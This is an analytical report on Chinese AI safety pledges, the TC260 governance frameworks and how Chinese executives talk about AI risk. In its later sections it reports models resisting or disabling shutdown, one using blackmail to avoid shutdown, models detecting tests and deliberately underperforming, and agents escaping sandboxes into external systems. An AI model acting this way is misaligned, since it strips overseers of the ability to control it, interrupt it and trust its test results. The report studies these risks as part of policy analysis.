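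Foreign influence is an unconvincing explanation for the removal. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists warning about loss of control, spoke at the session where CAICT launched the revision, and the Shanghai Consensus appeared the same week. If the drafters had wanted to please these guests, they would have kept "uncontrollable" and made it more precise. The pledge lacks that precision, even though one of the institutes presenting it, the Shanghai laboratory, had the knowledge to provide it. With Concordia AI, the laboratory published a risk management framework containing red lines and early warning signs for self-replication, scheming and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and tested 18 models against them.

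Official disapproval of the topic does not explain it either. Premier Li Qiang told the same conference that humanity should always control AI. Zheng Nanning, who had lectured the Politburo in April, warned there that a system in charge of its own training could exceed human forecasts and control. TC260's draft list of standards from January 2025 included a proposed guide to AI guardrails, meant to address loss of control. Two months after the conference, the same committee made preventing loss of control a governing principle of Framework 2.0.

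The companies had a motive to want the clause changed. By the summer of 2025 many of them were selling agents, and a promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in a product undercuts the advertising for it. "Abuse" implies that a customer or a criminal is at fault. But this motive doesn't easily explain why the rewritten clause also drops bias and discrimination, which companies discuss in public without much discomfort, and there is no direct evidence that any signatory asked for the change.

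A more likely reason is that CAICT's leaders had begun to associate "frontier risk" with weapons. Yu Xiaohui, the institute's president, warned at the launch that advanced AI could be misused in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. "Abuse in frontier fields" and "high-risk scenarios" would be a cautious way of expressing the same worry in a pledge. The word "abuse" was also in general official use. It appears in the Action Plan, released the same day, and the CAC named a 2025 enforcement campaign after the "abuse of AI technology". The Alibaba–Tsinghua paper of 2024 had paired loss of control with misuse (滥用), but the July 2025 drafters kept only misuse.

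The only evidence for this explanation is one speech and a common word, so it is just the best of several possible explanations. Concordia AI notes that the revised text never defines the frontier risks it is meant to prevent.

### Whose language is it?

CAICT states in its January 2026 report that it researched, drafted and released the December pledge through the alliance. Companies may have commented on drafts, as members of an industry body normally would. But a state institute wrote the pledge, so its similarities to official documents mostly show that parts of the state use similar language.

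The July text is even less clearly the companies' own. Its preamble names the members of the institutes' network as the initiators and adds a sentence saying that CAICT leads the work. The network's founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. CAICT's announcement mentions "signatory companies" as partners in putting the text into practice but lists none. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek, and gives no sign that anyone withdrew. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* therefore reads too much into the revision when it treats it as a second round of commitments and finds DeepSeek's absence conspicuous. Companies later reported their progress under the six headings of the December text. It is unclear whether any company has separately endorsed the July version, which mentions abuse.

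DeepSeek's signature still has some meaning because its managers let CAICT publish the sentence about uncontrollable elements above the company's name, even though they did not write it. They also had a practical reason to take part. Singer recounts that in 2019 and 2020 working groups of the same alliance, led by CAICT officials, made recommendations and drew up a self-discipline pledge, which became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembered this might sign early to influence the next set of rules, or just to avoid standing out.

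China Media Project objects to Singer's description of the pledge as part of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers. It argues that the party's political aims for AI seriously constrain individual companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. This counts against reading the pledge as a free statement of belief. It matters less for Singer's narrower claim about where the wording came from, since an institute can borrow wording from Seoul regardless of what the signatories believe.

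The commitments are best treated as official language that companies accepted. The companies' own language is in what they wrote in response.

### What the signatories disclosed

CAICT gave the signatories until 15 March 2025 to send details of their safety teams, test data and, ideally, how they evaluated risk. In July it opened a website where 18 companies described their work in 43 entries, arranged under the six commitments. At least four of the 22 signatories were missing. The entries cover team structures, risk baselines, methods for simulating attacks and emergency procedures. Concordia AI found them rather generic and not very informative about any one company's practice.

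CAICT's January 2026 report gives some more concrete examples of company practice. China Mobile has issued internal guidance on AI risks in its infrastructure and services. Tencent's security researchers built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI component for weaknesses, and iFlytek audits the code of its training platform. These practices match the commitments on risk management and infrastructure well.

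In a passage on setting limits for AI development, CAICT separates a company's basic compliance lines from its criteria for frontier risk. It illustrates the compliance lines with Alibaba's rules on personal data, content, model security and intellectual property, but for frontier risk it uses an American example, OpenAI's four levels of danger. CAICT, a state institute, had been collecting Chinese practice for almost a year, so it would presumably have used a Chinese example if it had a good one.

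By now CAICT itself was writing about AI escaping human control in much more detail than it had put into either pledge. The report describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid shutdown in 84 per cent of runs. It also cites research on models that behave better when they detect a test. Its closing pages raise the possibility that AI could surpass human intelligence and even become self-aware. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes another CAICT report that sorts frontier risks into "alignment resistance" and self-awareness. Self-awareness is in Framework 1.0 but not in the scientists' red lines, so CAICT probably took that risk from the state's list, though it took its experiments from abroad.

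CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, among others, for supporting the January report. Their support does not mean that the report's passages on shutdown and blackmail express their views, but it does mean that their dealings with the institute touched on the subject.

In the January report, CAICT proposes to verify the disclosures through tests, trial environments and outside partners. The report does not announce a third version of the pledge, and it is unclear whether CAICT has revised the commitments since. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute had already released results in July 2025 for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating one a "controllable risk", three low and nine medium. Most of its published results are anonymous, so customers cannot tell which company's model did badly. In February 2026 CAICT added frontier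 risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Such a benchmark could eventually do more than the pledge to make companies measure loss of control, but only if the results name the companies.

Outside China, the original pledge has had more lasting recognition than the revision. China Daily reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review led by Bengio, cites the commitments of 17 Chinese companies, the number that signed in December 2024.

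### Frontier safety frameworks

In a frontier safety framework, a developer explains which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what it would do if it found them. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to write one, but the Chinese pledge covers only disclosure of safety measures in general, so most of its signatories have never committed to writing a framework.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, compared eight companies. It found published frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba's safety chapter of April 2025 does not serve as such a framework because it leaves out catastrophic risk. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. AI Frontiers states that none of the Chinese companies that signed in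 Seoul had fulfilled the commitments, but adds that compliance was patchy everywhere.

The comparison covered only three of the 22 signatories, and its findings date from 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI in the United States and Mistral in France. A failing grade does not show that a company still lacks a framework, since xAI had one and failed.

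Z.ai has since acted more in line with the commitments it signed. On 14 August 2026 the company announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons. The delay fits the first commitment of December 2024, on safety measures for open-source models, though it addressed misuse by hackers rather than a model escaping control. It still falls well short of a safety threshold, because Z.ai set the release date in advance and did not say what test result would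 have led it to withhold the weights altogether.

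## How executives described AI risk, January 2025 to June 2026

CAICT drafted the safety pledge, so a company's signature on it reveals little about how its managers describe AI risk. Speeches and share prospectuses are closer to the managers' own language. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax are comparable because all four say they want to build AI that matches or surpasses people, and all made substantial public statements in the last four months of 2025. Those statements were mostly about superintelligence, unemployment, competition and lawsuits. Alibaba's chief executive and a DeepSeek researcher both predicted machines more intelligent than humans, but neither described one escaping human control.

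| Speaker or document | Date and venue | Risks named | Nearest state wording | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | 24 September 2025, company conference, Hangzhou | Weak privacy in the usual way of running models | None | Not mentioned in any sense |
| Chen Deli, DeepSeek | 7 November 2025, World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | Unemployment, shocks to the social order, danger to human safety | "Social order" in Framework 1.0; falling demand for labour in Framework 2.0 | Not mentioned in any sense, though AI as a "subject" smarter than people comes near the escape sense |
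| Zhipu, share prospectus | 30 December 2025, Hong Kong | Chiefly competition, reliance on others' computing power, changing regulation | None for these three | Not one of these three |
| MiniMax, draft listing document | Late 2025, Hong Kong | Losses, copyright claims, misuse by users, inaccurate output | Similar subjects in Framework 1.0, but no shared phrase | Inaccurate output comes near the operational sense; escape does not appear in the warning on flaws and misuse |

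### Alibaba's path to superintelligence

In his speech at Yunqi, Alibaba's annual technology conference, Eddie Wu discussed artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that surpasses human intelligence and can improve itself. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025), a newsletter essay on the event, calls the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea.

Wu divided the path to ASI into three stages. *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* (Li, 2025) gives their Chinese names. In the first, "emergence of intelligence" (智能涌现), models learn from human knowledge recorded in text. In the second, "autonomous action" (自主行动), they use tools and write code to pursue goals that people set. Wu placed the industry at this stage. In the third, "self-iteration" (自我迭代), AI surpasses humans.

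According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), one of the third stage's two requirements is direct access to raw data from the physical world. Wu gave the example of a car company that asks an AI to plan next year's car. Today the AI would work mainly from customer surveys. With all the data from the vehicles themselves, he said, it could design a far better car than any number of human meetings could produce.

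The other requirement is self-learning. An AI would build the infrastructure for its own training, improve the flow of data into it and upgrade its own architecture. It would also keep learning while in use, adjusting its weights after each round of feedback. Wu expected an early form of ASI to emerge after many such rounds.

Scientists who worry about loss of control consider much the same process dangerous. Self-improvement without human approval crosses one of the red lines of March 2024, and Zheng Nanning had warned at WAIC about systems that control their own training. Wu's plan would not necessarily cross the red line, but he did not discuss whether people would approve each upgrade.

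Wu's speech also contrasts sharply with Framework 2.0, which TC260 had published nine days earlier. Wu looked forward to the kind of sudden leap that worried TC260, and expected progress to exceed people's imagination once AI passed a "singularity". The framework lists falling demand for labour among the wider social risks of AI, whereas Wu said the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-like general abilities, was to free people from 80 per cent of routine work. TC260 was also concerned about computing centres' electricity use. Wu said Alibaba Cloud's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, and presented this as a measure of the company's ambition.

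The speech came nine days after Framework 2.0, too soon to be a reply. But TC260 acknowledges Alibaba as a contributor to the framework, so some of the company's staff knew what it contained. Ignorance within the company is therefore a poor explanation for the speech's omissions, though Wu himself may never have read the document.

The official terms for acceptable AI, "safe", "reliable" and "controllable", also do not appear in Geopolitechs' English transcript of the speech, although Robin Li of Baidu had called "safe and controllable" the highest principle for an AI company at a similar public event in 2018. Wu's main terms, AGI and ASI, come from international discussion of AI. The official summary of the April 2025 Politburo session contains neither term, and afraw quotes Matt Sheehan's observation that China's national "AI+" policy does not treat AGI as the driver of change.

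Near the end, Wu asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. That question leads researchers to discuss control, but Wu answered it by talking about productivity. He said "We are optimistic about the future" and described programmers who give one instruction in the evening and have a working system by morning. He expected every household and factory to have large numbers of agents and robots working around the clock.

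All those agents would need computing power, which Alibaba Cloud sells. Wu kept the company's plan to spend 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years and said more spending would follow. He predicted that only five or six cloud platforms worldwide could meet the demand. A warning about self-improving AI would not have suited this sales pitch. He did list weaknesses of using models on remote servers, including a lack of long-term memory, slow responses and inadequate privacy. He expected future models to run on all kinds of devices, including people's own, and Alibaba gives away models for this purpose.

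Politics may also have shaped the speech. afraw recounts that after Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in 2020, the authorities halted the share sale of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and Alibaba's leaders stopped talking about grand visions. During the crackdown on technology companies that followed, other founders fell back on technical jargon or stayed silent. In this account, DeepSeek's success restored their confidence. That would explain why an executive felt able to talk about superintelligence in 2025, but he may have talked only about its benefits because optimism still seemed politically safer than alarm.

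Other people at Alibaba had been more cautious in the 2024 paper with Tsinghua and the safety chapter of April 2025, but those were policy and technical documents, while Wu was addressing developers and customers. Treating any of these sources as the company's single view of AI risk would be a mistake.

### DeepSeek's warning at Wuzhen

Six weeks after Wu's speech, DeepSeek sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, to the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025) describes the conference as government-organised. The company rarely spoke in public, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not attend. tech360.tv (2025) reports that Wu Shaoqing, DeepSeek's head of AI governance, had joined a panel on ethical guard rails in Hangzhou earlier in 2025, so RTHK is not quite right to call Chen's visit the company's first public appearance in almost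 a year.

Chen shared the stage with the heads of five other Hangzhou companies. The moderator, Alibaba Cloud founder Wang Jian, asked him how open-source models could help AI benefit society more widely. According to Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*, Chen replied that AI offered more opportunities in the short term but might bring greater risks in the long run.

He divided the future into three periods and gave technology companies a different duty in each. For the first three to five years, people and AI would enjoy a honeymoon, because AI could not yet do many jobs alone but made its users more productive. Companies should be "evangelists" who make the technology cheap and accessible. In five to ten years, AI would begin to replace some workers, and companies should be "whistleblowers" who tell the public which jobs and skills are about to lose their value. In ten to twenty years, AI might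 replace most jobs and disrupt the social order, and companies would have to be "guardians" who protect people's safety and help rebuild society.

Chen, who called himself an optimist about technology and a pessimist about society, argued that the Industrial Revolution was a poor guide to how AI would affect jobs. Its machines were tools that assisted human intelligence, and new occupations replaced the old ones. AI could become an intelligent "subject", smarter than people, so there might not be enough new work for those it displaced. He did not think anyone could stop this, because some company would always keep going. To earn exceptional profits from AI, that company would have to capture the value created by replacing human labour.

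Everything he specified concerns the social effects of AI that works as intended. He did not mention AI that resists being switched off, copies itself or deceives its operators. "Protect human safety" could cover such dangers, but it could equally refer to unrest among the unemployed.

His later remarks make it less likely that he had escape in mind. He complained that a model cannot learn from experience as people do, because its parameters are fixed after training. He wanted models to learn "continually and autonomously" in realistic environments, which is close to Wu's third stage. Chen also expected progress to become discontinuous once AI passed certain thresholds. TC260 had similarly allowed for a sudden leap in intelligence, but Chen saw the prospect as a reason to be optimistic about technology.

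Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, argues that Chen raised a topic Beijing had spent years trying to suppress. If so, Chen departed from the official line on an official stage. But Framework 2.0 had contained a similar prediction about demand for labour seven weeks earlier, so the topic was permissible in at least one official document. A standards committee's text reaches far fewer people than a panel with a celebrated start-up on it, however. Thorbecke may therefore be right about mass media, and Chen may still have stayed within what experts were allowed to discuss. It is unclear whether the organisers knew in advance what he would say.

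### Chen's warning, phrase by phrase

The phrases in the table come from the part of Chen's answer about the most distant period and from the comparison that follows. The wording is from the English transcript, and readers can check it against a second English version in Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025).

| Chen's words | Nearest state text | Nearest international source | Likely origin |
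|---|---|---|---|
| "ten to twenty years out" | None of the frameworks gives a timetable | Dated forecasts of human-level AI are common | International habit, with his own dates |
| "AI may replace most jobs" | Framework 2.0, on falling demand for labour | A common theme everywhere | Impossible to tell |
| "our current social order will face major shocks" | Framework 1.0, on challenges to the traditional social order | Not in the scientists' red lines | Possibly the state |
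| "guardians of humanity" | No comparable role for companies | Not in the scientists' red lines | Probably his own |
| "protect human safety" | *Anquan* occurs throughout | "Safety" occurs throughout | Impossible to tell |
| "we are inventing intelligence itself" | None | A familiar way of presenting AGI | International |
| AI as a "subject" that can become "smarter than humans" | Framework 1.0, on self-aware AI | The idea of superintelligence | An international idea in philosophical terms |

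"Social order" is the only phrase here that might come from TC260, and the evidence for that is weak. The entry in Framework 1.0 is about changing attitudes, whereas Chen predicted that mass unemployment would break the existing arrangement of society. The phrase is also ordinary political vocabulary in China. He also did not use Framework 2.0's language about the forces and relations of production, which would have been much stronger evidence of borrowing. His remark about capturing the value of labour sounds faintly Marxist, but an investor could make the same point.

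The two English versions agree on the words that matter most for this comparison, "evangelists", "guardians" and "subject". The second version also keeps a contrast between AI as a subject and earlier inventions as "objects" of human intelligence, which suggests that Chen was thinking in philosophical terms when he chose "subject". The translators differ on the last duty. One wrote that companies should help to "reshape social order", and the other that they should rebuild a "future social framework". Wording that closely matches a state text in one translation could therefore easily not match it in another.

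Chen had used official language earlier in the discussion. While introducing DeepSeek, he linked its open-source work to the belief in openness and cooperation behind a "shared future in cyberspace", Beijing's slogan for its internet diplomacy. The phrase suited the host and the occasion. In his answer about risk, he used no comparable slogan and did not say "controllable" or "unprecedented", although Xi's sentence about unprecedented risks had appeared in two major state texts that year.

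DeepSeek also describes its purpose in international terms. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reports that Chen said the team's core goal is to achieve AGI (以实现AGI为核心目标), using the English abbreviation. He therefore seems to have combined a goal common to AI laboratories around the world with a scheme of three duties that was probably his own.

### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors

At the end of 2025, Zhipu and MiniMax were both preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, which required each to publish a prospectus with a section on risks to investors. A company's lawyers have good reason to list too many risks, since shareholders may sue if it leaves out one it knew about. An omission from a prospectus is therefore more informative than an omission from a speech. But the section is meant to cover risks to the company's value, not every harm the company might do to others.

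MiniMax describes itself in the overview of its draft listing document as working towards AI that can perform the full range of human intellectual tasks. The risks it lists first are financial and legal. It had lost US$465 million in 2024 and US$512 million in the first nine months of 2025. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery were suing it because its video service, Hailuo AI, could produce their characters. The complaint covered about 500 registered works, at up to US$150,000 each, so the company estimated that it could have to pay at most US$75 million.

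MiniMax then warned of flaws in AI and inappropriate use of it, including biased applications, misuse by outsiders, illegal or obscene content, and inaccurate analyses and forecasts. TC260's Framework 1.0 covers all of these subjects, but a lawyer could have thought of them without it. One sentence of the warning, on flawed output leading to competitive, legal, "ethical or reputational harm", appears in almost the same form in other AI companies' Hong Kong filings. Companies evidently share wording in these filings, as they do in state-sponsored pledges, but the shared wording in the filings is more likely to come from legal drafting than from Beijing.

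In the same warning, MiniMax concedes that it cannot control how people use its models, even with user agreements in place. The danger it describes comes from customers, as does the "abuse" that CAICT added to the revised safety pledge in July 2025. The warning does not mention a model that its developers cannot control.

In the draft, MiniMax treats the autonomy of AI systems as a commercial opportunity. It reports that customers increasingly want systems with lasting memory that can use tools and carry out tasks on their own, and it mentions alignment among the things that leading developers invest in to meet demand. MiniMax warns investors that it may lose business if it falls behind its competitors, whereas a safety researcher would ask whether demand for autonomy might grow faster than the work on alignment.

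The main risks in Zhipu's prospectus of 30 December were also commercial. Rapid technical progress could make its models obsolete, it depended on other companies for computing power, and new Chinese regulations might be costly to follow. MiniMax warned that officials could make it restrict or withdraw a product because of what users did with it. Both documents present the Chinese state as a source of business risk, so a company might well study TC260's frameworks closely without using their language with investors.

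MiniMax issued its final prospectus on 31 December, the day after Zhipu issued its own. Nineteen months earlier, Zhipu had promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In its results statement of March 2026, published under its listed name, Knowledge Atlas, it instead gave investors a formula for the commercial value of AGI, which multiplies the "upper bound of intelligence" by the number of tokens that customers consume. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge for them.) Zhipu called a breakthrough at that upper bound "the only physical first principle of this era".

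The formula is compatible with the Seoul promise, because a more intelligent model is not necessarily too dangerous to release. But the formula has no term for risk. Holding back a very capable model would reduce token sales, so a company that followed the formula alone would always release it. Zhipu's decision in August 2026 to delay the weights of GLM-5.3 suggests that its managers also consider other things.

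### Whether venue or product explains the pattern

Wu said far less about danger at his own company's conference than Chen did at Wuzhen, in front of state officials and media. Chen raised the subject of risk himself, in answer to a question about something else, and said more than politeness required. These two cases don't fit the explanation that such differences arise because executives use official language at official venues and speak more freely elsewhere.

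Wu also spoke at Wuzhen, on the same day as Chen, with the same sales message he had given in September. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025) reports that he again described three stages of AI and the enormous computing power they would require. Only the second stage clearly changed. In September Wu had called that stage autonomous action and said AGI was "inevitable", while Zhang's report of the November speech calls the stage AGI and treats it as a present reality. Wu may have become more confident in those six weeks, or Zhang may have simplified his argument.

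The venue matters more for the courtesies around a speech, such as Chen's slogan about cyberspace, which fits Wuzhen but would have sounded odd in a technical paper. The venue can also matter when someone else supplies the text. Zhipu's most explicit language about intolerable risk comes from the Seoul commitments, which foreign governments brokered.

A second explanation is that executives mention only the risks that their own products address. This fits Wu well, because he had a remedy to offer for inadequate privacy and the other weaknesses he listed. It also fits Huang Xiaohuang of the design software company Many Core, who spoke on the same panel as Chen. Huang said that large models were reducing the number of creative office jobs, which would leave his firm with fewer customers, and that it was therefore moving from charging people to charging machines.

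Chen is much harder to fit into this pattern. DeepSeek's cheap models might help people through the honeymoon, but they do nothing for those who lose their jobs ten years later. If he was right, products like DeepSeek's would cause those losses. Feng Ji, whose company makes the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, is another exception. He told the panel that a few companies might gain control of AI and use it to dominate others. A game studio can't do much about that danger. But he added that DeepSeek's low prices and open models had made him more hopeful.

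The prospectuses fit neither explanation. MiniMax had no product that would solve its copyright dispute, and a stock exchange filing is formal but is not a place for party slogans. The purpose of each statement explains more. Wu wanted customers to expect high demand for computing. MiniMax and Zhipu wanted investors to know about potential losses so that the companies would be harder to sue. Chen was a researcher on a discussion panel with nothing in particular to promote, and he may have had more freedom to speak than a chief executive. But this explanation is easy to fit to known cases, so it needs testing on new ones.

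Two complete speeches are very little evidence of what Chinese executives leave out. If one speech in three mentioned an AI escaping human control, two speeches picked at random would both omit the subject 44 per cent of the time, while ten would all omit it less than 2 per cent of the time. Wu's and Chen's speeches were also not picked at random. Foreign observers translated them because one promised superintelligence and the other sounded an alarm, so they are probably more dramatic than the average executive's speech. That makes it slightly more significant that neither mentioned escape, but it doesn't show what the leaders of Baidu, Tencent, Moonshot AI, SenseTime, 360 or iFlytek said in the same period.

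A larger collection would help most if it included statements by the same executive on the same subject to different audiences, for example at a ministry's forum and in an interview with a foreign journalist. Wu's two speeches come closest, but he was promoting computing power in both. Even a good pair of statements would not settle the second explanation, because an executive has the same products to sell to every audience. A test of that explanation would need to check whether a company began to discuss a danger only after it had a remedy to sell.

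## Xi's speech, the third framework and the companies' response, July to December 2026

Xi Jinping opened the 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 17 July and said that AI must always be under human control. It was his first time attending the event, according to Concordia AI. Framework 3.0, which TC260 published on 14 September, contains several of his phrases. It is much harder to trace the language into statements by company executives. There is better evidence of companies' actions in late 2026 than of their leaders' statements.

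### Four questions and a call for control

Xi (2026) said in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* that people had to answer four questions posed by the times: how to get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can adapt to the ethical problems that technology creates, and how everyone can benefit from AI while the divide between rich and poor users keeps widening.

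The first question resembles one that Eddie Wu of Alibaba had asked his customers ten months earlier, about how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. Writers on AI have asked the same thing for decades, so the resemblance is not evidence of borrowing.

Xi then made four observations, on innovation, risk, culture and international cooperation. In the second, he called on countries to "strengthen risk-awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable", and said AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity". He said countries should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, set up laws and systems for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent abuse and malicious use, and keep AI under human control. He closed the passage by opposing attempts to overstretch the idea of national security in AI or put one country's security above that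 of others. He named no country, but he was probably criticising American restrictions on chip exports.

Most of this language had appeared in earlier documents. The monitoring, warning and response systems come from the Politburo session of April 2025, and the formula about human control dates from the ethical norms of 2021. The phrase "inherent and secondary risks" was newer, and Xi's speechwriters probably took it from TC260's risk classification. "Inherent" had named one of the committee's categories since 2024, and "secondary" is one of its two English words for the category it added in 2025. The committee later drew on Xi's speech, so a company that now talks about "secondary risks" could have learned the term from either source.

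In a later passage on China's own policy, Xi said that rules and ethical principles would let the "fine steed of AI" gallop with speed and stability. At the United Nations in 2023, Zhang Jun had compared AI to a runaway wild horse. In Xi's metaphor the horse is already under control, which suits a leader describing his own government's record. Xi did not explain in either passage of his speech how an AI might escape control.

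Xi spent more of the speech on international cooperation than on the dangers of AI. He celebrated the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and offered 30 countries an AI weather-warning system.

Many executives probably first read about the speech in shorter reports. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) includes the speech's mentions of risk awareness, "secure and controllable" and human control, but leaves out the inherent and secondary risks and the monitoring system. An executive who repeats the omitted phrases has probably read the full speech, the framework or a longer briefing.

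### The speech in Framework 3.0

TC260 opens the preface of Framework 3.0 with two of Xi's sentences, joined and barely changed. The table compares Xinhua's English text of the speech with TC260's Chinese and includes an assessment of how strongly each match points to the speech rather than another source.

| Xi, 17 July | Framework 3.0, 14 September | Evidence of borrowing from the speech |
|---|---|---|
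| An "unprecedented period of active innovation" | Preface: 前所未有的活跃期 | Strong, together with the next row |
| Intelligent connectivity, human-machine collaboration, cross-sector integration, joint creation and sharing | Preface: 万物智联、人机协同、跨界融合、共创分享 | Strong: the same four terms in the same order |
| Four questions "posed by our times" | Preface: 四个"时代之问" | Strong |
| Strengthen risk awareness; secure and controllable AI | Preface: 强化风险意识、确保安全可控 | Strong as a pair, weak separately |
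| Alignment of development strategies, governance rules and technical standards | Principle 1.4: 发展战略、治理规则、技术标准的对接协调 | Strong |
| Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Principle 1.5: 法律法规、技术监测、风险预警、应急响应 | Moderate: mostly in the 2025 Politburo summary |
| AI "always under human control" | Principle 1.5: 始终处于人类控制之下 | Weak: in official use since 2021 |

TC260 says in the preface that it is seeking the correct answers to the four questions. It does not repeat the questions, evidently because it expected readers to know them. It also calls the pair about risk awareness and controllable AI a guiding principle, and Xinhua repeated that pair in the official notice of the release.

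Xi's influence on TC260's wording is clearer here than in any earlier case in this field. When CAICT published its revised safety pledge in July 2025, it used wording from 2023, although Xi had used a newer phrase three months earlier. TC260 followed Xi's latest wording much more closely. Its preface left out his older phrase, "unprecedented risks and challenges", and used the speech's milder-sounding "governance challenges" (治理挑战).

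Xi's wording appears mostly in the preface and the principles. The entries on how models and agents fail contain much more technical detail, none of which was in his remarks on risk. TC260 has published a framework every September, so its drafters had probably written much of the technical text before 17 July and added his wording afterwards. If so, the borrowed phrases show political loyalty and fast editing, but little about where the committee got its understanding of the risks.

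### Self-improvement, deception and refused shutdown

In one sentence of the preface, TC260 goes well beyond what Xi said. It writes that AI already shows a tendency to accelerate itself, with models and algorithms learning and optimising on their own and improving themselves recursively. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of technical change will exceed human foresight and control.

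Recursive self-improvement means that an AI helps to build a better AI, which is then better at building the next one. A model might write more efficient training code for its successor, and the successor might find improvements that no human engineer had considered. In Framework 2.0, TC260 had allowed for a sudden leap in intelligence without saying what would cause it. In the third framework, it gave recursive self-improvement as the mechanism.

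The warning has several possible sources. Zheng Nanning's remarks at the 2025 WAIC about systems in charge of their own training closely resemble the committee's wording. At the 2026 conference, Concordia AI held a forum where Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and others discussed recursive self-improvement. The scientists' red lines of March 2024 also included self-improvement. Wu of Alibaba is a less likely source, because he had looked forward to the same process.

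In the framework, TC260 lists "behaviour deviates from expectations" (行为偏离预期) among the inherent risks of models, in the same group as hallucination. According to the entry, to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass its safeguards. It may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

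A box beside the entry describes three kinds of case, which TC260 attributes to reports from the industry. In the first, models ordered to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task. In the second, models noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. In the third, models trying to raise their test scores exploited weaknesses in their environment, broke out of isolation and entered real external systems.

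TC260 does not name the models or their developers, but two of the cases are easy to match with known reports. In January 2026, CAICT had described research on models that detect tests, as well as OpenAI's o3 resisting shutdown. The break-in fits a July episode in which OpenAI agents got out of control and intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*, a Romanian version of a Reuters report.

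On 1 September, before the framework came out, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about advanced models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety limits and attack real production systems, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. A sandbox is a sealed environment where engineers run a program they do not yet trust. The warning is so similar to TC260's third case that both probably came from the same briefing on foreign incidents.

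The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes a system harder to control and interrupt, and the results of its safety tests harder to trust. The last problem is awkward for Chinese regulators, who rely heavily on testing. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on the website of China National Radio, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Three layers of testing are much better than one at catching a careless company, but they help less against a model that recognises a test, since it might behave well in all three. Li also wants testers to keep changing the content and scenarios of their tests, which would make the tests harder, but not impossible, to recognise.

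### From last place in 2024

Framework 1.0 covered AI becoming uncontrollable in the last entry on its list, with one sentence about the future. The subject now appears in several places.

| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the principles | No principle on loss of control | Fifth of five: trustworthy application and preventing loss of control |
| Among the risks | Last of 26 entries, under ethics | Unexpected model behaviour under inherent risks; breaking away from human control under derivative risks |
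| Timing | The future | Industry has already reported some of the behaviour |
| Why the AI acts | Self-awareness and a search for power | To finish a task or raise a test score |
| Self-improvement | Absent | In the preface |
| Deception | Absent | In the entry on unexpected behaviour |
| Cyberattacks an AI starts by itself | Absent; people use AI to attack | A separate entry and a box |

The last three rows are the most useful for tracing influence. The 2024 drafters left out the parts of the scientists' red lines on self-improvement, deception and attacks that an AI carries out on its own, but by 2026 the framework included all three. The scientists may have persuaded the committee, and Chinese participants in their meetings were well placed to do so. But by then the drafters could also read incident reports from American laboratories, and those are the reports they cite. Knowing the red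 lines may have helped them see why the incidents mattered.

TC260 has also changed its explanation of the danger. In 2024 it described an AI that becomes self-aware and competes with people for power. The new entry on unexpected behaviour describes a model that disables a shutdown script because it could not finish its work if it were switched off. The model does not have to be self-aware to do this, and engineers can test for this behaviour much more easily than for self-awareness.

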